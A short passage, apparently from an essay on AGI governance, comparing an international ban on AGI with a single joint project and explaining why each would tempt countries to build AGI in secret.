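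A ban and a single project would tempt countries to cheat for different reasons. Countries outside a single project would have to trust it not to dominate them, so they would have a strong motive to build their own AGI in secret. A ban would require the US to give up its lead, which might make it easier for China to accept. But a country that broke a ban would have no authorised project ahead of it, so even a small secret programme might build AGI first if inspectors took too long to find it.
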